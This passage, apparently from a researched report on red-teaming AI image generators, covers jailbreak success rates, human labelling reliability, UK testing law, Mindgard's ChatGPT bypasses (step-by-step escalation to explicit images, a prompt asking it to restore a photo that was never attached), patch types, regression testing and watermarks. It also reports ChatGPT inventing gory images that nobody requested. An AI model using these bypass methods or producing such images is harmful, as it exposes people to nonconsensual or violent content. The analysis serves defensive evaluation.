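| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 8 | 33.7% |

By this formula, the 13.3% for DALL·E 3 works out to about 4.7% per picture. In practice some prompts work repeatedly and others never do, so the rate per picture could be from 4.4%, if each successful prompt worked only once, to 13.3%, if each worked every time.

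The same run can have two valid success rates, depending on whether successes are counted per prompt or per picture. For FGPI, the calibrated grader found success on 6.7% of prompts but in only 2.9% of pictures. RPG-RT's three explicit pictures are 0.3% of its 990 attempts, but if they came from three different prompts, it succeeded on 9% of its 33 prompts.

Headlines sometimes give a rate with the wrong denominator. AI or Not (2026), a company that sells software for detecting AI content, tested whether 16 image models would make fake government identity documents. It reported in its headline that 92% of models failed, but in the text that 92% of 75 attempts to get a fake document succeeded. The text must be right, because 69 of 75 is exactly 92%, while no whole number of models out of 16 comes to 92%.

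A determined attacker cares mainly about succeeding once. At a success rate of 3.3% per prompt, someone using RISE's best strategies on GPT-Image-2 would need about 90 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one explicit picture. Typing that many by hand is tedious, but a program could send them easily unless the provider notices the failed attempts and suspends the account.

### How far to trust the human labels

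People had to confirm RISE's main results, but those people belonged to the team that built the attack. They also received little guidance on what counted as explicit. The study measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The annotators scored 0.46 to 0.57 on nudity, which is moderate, and only 0.24 to 0.38 on the other categories. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two annotators agreed on three pictures in four.

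Clearer instructions might have helped annotators agree. In *PC^2* (2026), a study of attacks that produce politically sensitive pictures, annotators first labelled 20 pictures without guidelines, discussed their disagreements and wrote shared rules. They then reached a kappa of 0.84 on another 20. Their task may also have been easier, since they had to decide whether a picture showed a particular public figure in a particular situation.

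White Circle also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI security and its study concludes that products leak and that older tests are unreliable. The company promises to publish its test program and several of its grading criteria, which would let outsiders check some of the work. It is withholding the successful prompts and pictures, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from regrading them.

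The researchers used Gemini to select pictures for human review. Any violation that Gemini missed probably went uncounted, which would make the success rates too low.

### From a leak rate to a number of pictures

Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, quotes OpenAI's figure of "more than 3 billion images" for its image products. Treating 3 billion as a weekly total is consistent with the four billion a week that OpenAI reported two months later. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt to get forbidden content. This share is an assumption, because OpenAI hasn't published the real one. With the 1.09% leak rate from OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, and one picture per request, the weekly number of leaks would be:

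3,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.0109 ≈ 3,300

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile requests. One in 1,000 would mean about 33,000 leaks a week, and one in 100,000 about 330. At four billion images a week, the original estimate rises to about 4,400.

The leak rate is uncertain too, because real attackers may be less skilled or more persistent than OpenAI's prompt writers. The calculation also leaves out accidental leaks from ordinary requests, which could matter as much as the attacks even if only one request in a million caused one.

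### Why child abuse imagery is hard to test for

Testers can ask a generator for adult nudity and look at what it produces, but if they ask for a sexual image of a child and the guardrails fail, they may have committed a crime. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that British developers could face criminal liability for creating and possessing such images, even during safety tests.

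Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as the child wearing glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues. A provider can also test separately whether its classifiers recognise children and nudity. But good results on both tests don't guarantee that the whole safety system will recognise the two together, especially in a drawing or an ambiguous scene.

Much of the evidence comes instead from material already online. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. These figures show that the problem is growing, but not which company's guardrails failed, or whether any did, since some offenders use downloadable models that they have retrained on abuse images.

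In November 2025, the British government proposed letting "authorised testers" check models before release, though some campaigners said more was needed (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Testers already had a partial solution for intimate images because adults, unlike children, can agree to the use of their own photographs, as the Reuters reporters did when they tested Grok.

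The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that protect chosen organisations from prosecution for testing. A developer must be chosen before it can rely on the new defence.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator designed for child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. According to the factsheet, the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. Researchers testing how easily someone could retrain an ordinary model to make abuse images may need the testing defence, because the experiment could create a generator that the Act bans. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes separate defences for Ofcom, the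 security services and people investigating crime. Kingsley Napley said the Act would take effect on 29 June, but in August the official online copy still marked the image-generator offence as not in force.

Permission to test in Britain would not protect a company that runs the same test in another country, and there is little sign so far of a testing defence like Britain's elsewhere. Laws on the images themselves also differ between countries. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law on this point.

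### What is missing for voice and music

Nothing on the scale of RISE seems to exist for voice or music generators. The closest equivalent for voice cloning is a set of 240 tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which the researchers judged clips they knew were fake.

A better test would first find out when people mistake a clone for the real speaker. Listeners could hear real recordings, clones and human impressionists without knowing which was which. Researchers could then choose the similarity score that best matched the listeners' judgements and use it to grade thousands of clips. They could clone the voices of consenting volunteers but give the cloning service no proof of consent. They would report separately how often the service accepted the request and how often the clone was convincing.

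For music, neither Roh and colleagues nor Terrence O'Brien measured how often altered songs got past Suno's checks or how often Suno wrongly blocked musicians' own work.

A fuller test could submit famous recordings, little-known ones and new songs written for the test, each in its original form and with a fixed set of alterations. Listeners would say whether they recognised the original in the output. The new songs would show how often the check blocks original work and how often listeners hear a coincidental resemblance. A recognisable copy would not necessarily break the law, because it might be a licensed cover.

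Tests of live speech also need to record how much the user heard before a filter stopped the reply. If every interrupted reply counts as a success for the filter, one stopped after two minutes scores the same as one stopped after two words.

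## How leaks are patched and why they reopen

Finding a leak helps only if the provider fixes it and checks that the fix works. In 2026 the British security company Mindgard reported two leaks in ChatGPT's image generator to OpenAI, and both reopened after OpenAI tried to close them.

### Two leaks that came back

Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes how Mindgard's researchers got ChatGPT to make mild nude pictures, moved in small steps to more explicit ones, and then added the faces of public figures. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) dates the first discovery to 1 January. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but a modified version of the method still worked.

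The second leak came from a small change to a joke prompt that many people had shared online. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026) explains that the user asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photograph but attached nothing. ChatGPT made up a picture instead of pointing out that the photograph was missing. The BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes unrequested pictures of a dead woman covered in blood, another woman tied up and gagged, and nudity.

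| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Mindgard reported the leak and received only an automated reply |
| Mid-June | OpenAI announced new safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard got past them with small changes to the prompt |
| 22 June | Mindgard published its own account |
| July | Mindgard found the same weakness in Grok |

The automated reply doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the report. Mindgard believes OpenAI tried to block the prompt before the BBC got involved, though the block was easy to get around. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from the publicity, but the BBC saw some of the pictures and OpenAI did not dispute them. Nobody published a success rate, so it is unclear how often the prompt worked before or after the repairs.

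An input filter had little to detect, because the prompt mentioned neither violence nor sex. The output filter should have had a better chance. ChatGPT titled one of the pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath", which even a simple text classifier could have flagged. The filter may have treated the picture as an exception, because OpenAI's rules allow extreme gore in some contexts, such as news, history and art.

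### Repairs from shallow to deep

OpenAI has not said exactly what it changed in June. It described "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", which suggests that the repair focused more on the prompts than on the pictures. A provider has six main ways to patch a leak. Companies rarely publish what repairs cost or how long they take, so the speeds and costs below are estimates based on the work involved.

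| Repair | Likely speed | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase | Hours | Blocks innocent uses of the phrase | Synonyms, misspellings and translations |
| Retrain a classifier on new examples | Days or weeks | Collecting and labelling examples | Requests unlike the examples |
| Change the written policy | Hours or days if a model reads the policy directly | Staff time and disputes over borderline cases | Content that the model misjudges under the new rule too |
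| Add a check at another stage | Weeks | Computing time, delay and more over-refusals | Content that looks harmless at every stage |
| Retrain the generator | Weeks or months | Large computing bills and possible damage to other abilities | Forbidden scenes built from permitted parts |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Every legitimate use | The same ability in another feature or product |

Blocking the phrase in Mindgard's prompt would also block a request from someone who wanted to restore a picture of their grandparents and forgot to attach it. A retrained classifier could distinguish the two cases better if its new examples included harmless restoration requests. Otherwise, it might flag requests just for containing the word "restore".

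The provider could change its policy to allow gore only when the user's request gives an acceptable context, such as a history lesson. A request that doesn't mention a subject gives no context, so the output filter would block a gory image however the prompt was worded. OpenAI's safety reasoning model applies written policies, which should make such a change quicker than with an ordinary classifier, but the model could still fail to recognise the gore.

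An extra check could detect when a request refers to an upload that is missing, and ask for the file. This would take few resources and cause almost no over-refusals, but it would close only this route. A provider may accept more duplication for the most serious harms. OpenAI, for example, runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the leak, believes the pictures reflect the images OpenAI trained the model on. Removing violent images from the training data might therefore help, but the filtering experiments showed that a model can piece together much of what was removed. OpenAI could more easily train the model to say so when it has received no photograph.

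Withdrawing a feature works fastest when the provider can identify every place that offers it. xAI's January restrictions on Grok worked in public replies but not on the website. A provider can also start with a shallow repair and replace it later, for example by blocking a phrase on the first day while collecting examples for a classifier. Once the reported prompt stops working, however, the provider may give the deeper repair lower priority.

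### Why a patch can look complete

Suppose the missing-photograph prompt produces a forbidden picture in 40 of 100 attempts. The provider first blocks the phrase and later retrains its classifier. These invented results show what different tests might find:

| Test, 100 attempts each | Before any repair | After the phrase block | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks from the reported prompt | 40 | 0 | 0 |
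| Leaks from rewordings used in the retraining | 38 | 33 | 2 |
| Leaks from held-out rewordings | 39 | 34 | 11 |
| Leaks from a different pretext with the same weakness | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| Ordinary photo restorations wrongly blocked | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Both repairs would look perfect to a team that retested only the reported prompt. The phrase block barely affected other prompts. Retraining helped much more, but the classifier did best on its training examples. Testing on held-out variants, which the provider keeps from the people and models making the repair, gives a fairer estimate of how well a repair works.

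Near-copies can spoil this test. If the provider writes 100 rewordings and splits them at random between training and testing, most of the test examples will closely resemble a training example. It is better to hold out whole groups, such as every variant in one language or every variant with a particular pretext. The provider also needs new test examples from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting a filter until it passes the same test are in effect training on it.

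A regression test checks that old leaks stay closed. The provider saves every prompt that has caused a leak and reruns them all after each change to the generator, the filters or the policy. A repair can stop working because a new generator produces subtler images, or because someone raised a filter's threshold to reduce over-refusals. The tests have to cover every mode and product, and should include permitted requests too.

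Testers also need to try each prompt many times. When Axios tried the jailbreak on Grok, the chatbot refused repeatedly, but Mindgard said that persistent attempts could still succeed. If a prompt works 10% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing only refusals. A tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching a prompt that works 5% of the time. It is also less clear that Grok's case is a failure, because its terms of service warn that some prompts may lead to sexual or violent output.

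Small test sets can also produce false alarms. When a test produces only a few leaks, as in many of OpenAI's categories, one more leak is no evidence that a gap has reopened.

Companies may also reopen gaps on purpose. Malwarebytes cites a Centre for the Governance of AI study that found some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken safeguards to match their competitors. A regression test would detect the resulting leaks, but the company might no longer consider them faults.

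### Suspending accounts and removing pictures

A provider can suspend a user who keeps trying to get forbidden content, even if it hasn't fixed the gap they found. Some people banned for illegal activity come back with new accounts, and OpenAI has an investigations team that looks for them. Suspension works less well where opening an account is free and anonymous. It also depends on accurate filters, because repeated refusals of harmless requests can make an innocent user look like someone who keeps seeking forbidden content.

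Takedown deals with copies that have already spread. Victims can ask the platform to remove a picture, or contact specialist bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a service called Take It Down, which is separate from the law of the same name. The service collects hashes, short codes calculated from reported images, so that companies can recognise the images without storing them.

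OpenAI compares uploaded images with this list across all its products, although customers who meet strict conditions can be exempt. The check can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image and editing it. It can't identify a newly generated picture, because nobody has reported that picture yet.

### Records and watermarks in images

Provenance signals show where a file came from. Under C2PA, a standard developed by a group of companies, the generator's provider attaches a signed record to the file. To make the record for a picture, the provider calculates a code from the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. The record can also list the tools and edits that produced the picture.

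The record is easy to lose because it accompanies the picture without being part of it. Taking a screenshot removes it, and resizing the picture or changing its file format can too, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that social media platforms routinely remove such data when users upload files. OpenAI has joined a conformance scheme meant to help platforms read and preserve its records, but the platforms still have to do so.

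In May 2026, OpenAI added Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT and its developer tools. SynthID changes the whole picture in ways that people can't see but a trained detector can recognise. It holds less information than a C2PA record but is much harder to lose by accident. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* gives its detection rate as over 99% after common edits. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that in July, a hoax picture of Senator Mitch McConnell still had a readable SynthID watermark after people had taken screenshots and shared them across several platforms.

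Edits by another AI generator could do more damage, because it may redraw the whole picture. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight research watermarks, not including SynthID, with five AI editors. The edits included changing objects, backgrounds and styles. After each edit, the researchers separately applied seven further changes, such as compression and blurring. The ranges below cover the five editors at their main settings.

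| Watermark | Detected after an AI edit | Average after one further change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark and Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

Most of the watermarks survived ordinary AI editing well, but the effect of repeated edits varied widely by method. After five edits in a row, the detection rate for Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five other methods stayed at 100%.

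A perfect detection rate can hide a weakening signal. Lee and Cho also measured how far apart the detector's scores were for marked and unmarked pictures:

*d′* = (average score with watermark − average score without) / √(average of the two variances)

For the six methods on which this measure was most informative, one edit left 56% to 70% of the original separation. Four methods kept a 100% detection rate through five edits even though their separation fell. The pass rate alone would not show that they had lost some of their margin against further changes.

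The detector in this study had a target false alarm rate of about 1%. That is reasonable for comparing watermarks, but a news agency that checked 10,000 genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 100. A public detector needs a much lower rate, so it will generally miss more weak watermarks.

The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to remove the watermark. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows exactly how the system works. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight notes that some people already offer tools they claim can remove SynthID. These claims don't prove that the tools work, but a missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore draws no conclusion when it finds neither a watermark nor a record.

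### When the checker gives the wrong answer

A watermark can survive and still mislead people if the software that reports it is unreliable. In January 2026, journalists at The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a White House photograph of an activist under arrest. Gemini first reported SynthID markers indicating that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. The journalists published a story on that basis, but later checks of the same picture gave different results.

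Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini could also mix up the results for different files within one chat. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's tests seemed to confirm this. A chatbot is convenient for checking a picture, but it can misreport what the detector found. A dedicated checker avoids this error by displaying the detector's result directly.

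### Watermarks in speech

Since July, OpenAI has also used SynthID to watermark supported audio. It lets developers connect its checker to their software, so a platform could scan recordings automatically when people upload them. But OpenAI has published no figures on how well the watermark survives a phone line, background music or re-recording through a loudspeaker. The results for images are no substitute, because they involve different watermarks and kinds of damage.

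Timing limits the benefit too. Someone who receives a call from what sounds like a relative is unlikely to record and upload it before deciding whether to send money. A phone company could in principle check calls as they happen, but it would need a detector that works on short, compressed speech and rarely raises false alarms. The watermark is more useful for a recording that circulates publicly, such as a fake speech by a politician.

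Both kinds of signal also depend on the generator's provider adding them. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required AI-generated audio, images and video to be marked, with penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land. Google has signed the accompanying code of practice, which requires detection tools that work across companies by February 2027. Such tools should reduce the need to try one company's checker after another, but they will do little about people who run a downloadable model and remove the marking.

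Provenance signals can also help with repairs. If a victim reports a sexual deepfake that contains OpenAI's watermark, OpenAI knows that its tools made or edited the picture and can add the case to its regression tests. The signal alone may not identify the prompt or the gap in the safeguards that allowed it.

### An endless contest, or a more expensive attack?

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, called protecting models "a game of cat and mouse" in the BBC's report on Mindgard. Better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. According to the report, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every AI system it tested in 2025, across a range of harmful requests. Both of Mindgard's leaks returned after small changes, which fits Chowdhury's description.

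A system can become harder to attack even if it still sometimes fails. Several older attacks no longer worked when the RISE researchers retried them, and RISE's own best strategies for nudity succeeded only about a quarter as often on GPT-Image-2 as on DALL·E 3. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reports that newer models are said to be even more prone to producing forbidden nude pictures, but the RISE results for GPT-Image-2 and DALL·E 3 suggest the opposite.

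The improvement does not extend to every kind of content. RISE got graphic violence from GPT-Image-2 more often than from DALL·E 3, and TYPO needed very few queries to produce pictures containing harmful text. Mindgard's second leak needed no attack program. OpenAI's figures add little support for a general improvement, because the fall in leaks from Images 2.0 to 2.5 was not statistically significant. The evidence that attacks have become rarer and harder to carry out is therefore fairly good for nudity on the strictest image generators but weak elsewhere.

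Forcing attackers to make more attempts matters most when the provider also acts on failed ones. Suppose it suspends an account after ten prompts, and each prompt succeeds independently at RISE's best rate for nudity, which is 13.3% on DALL·E 3 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. Before losing the account, an attacker would have a 76% chance of getting at least one explicit picture from DALL·E 3 and a 29% chance from GPT-Image-2. With four accounts, the chance on GPT-Image-2 would rise to about 74%.
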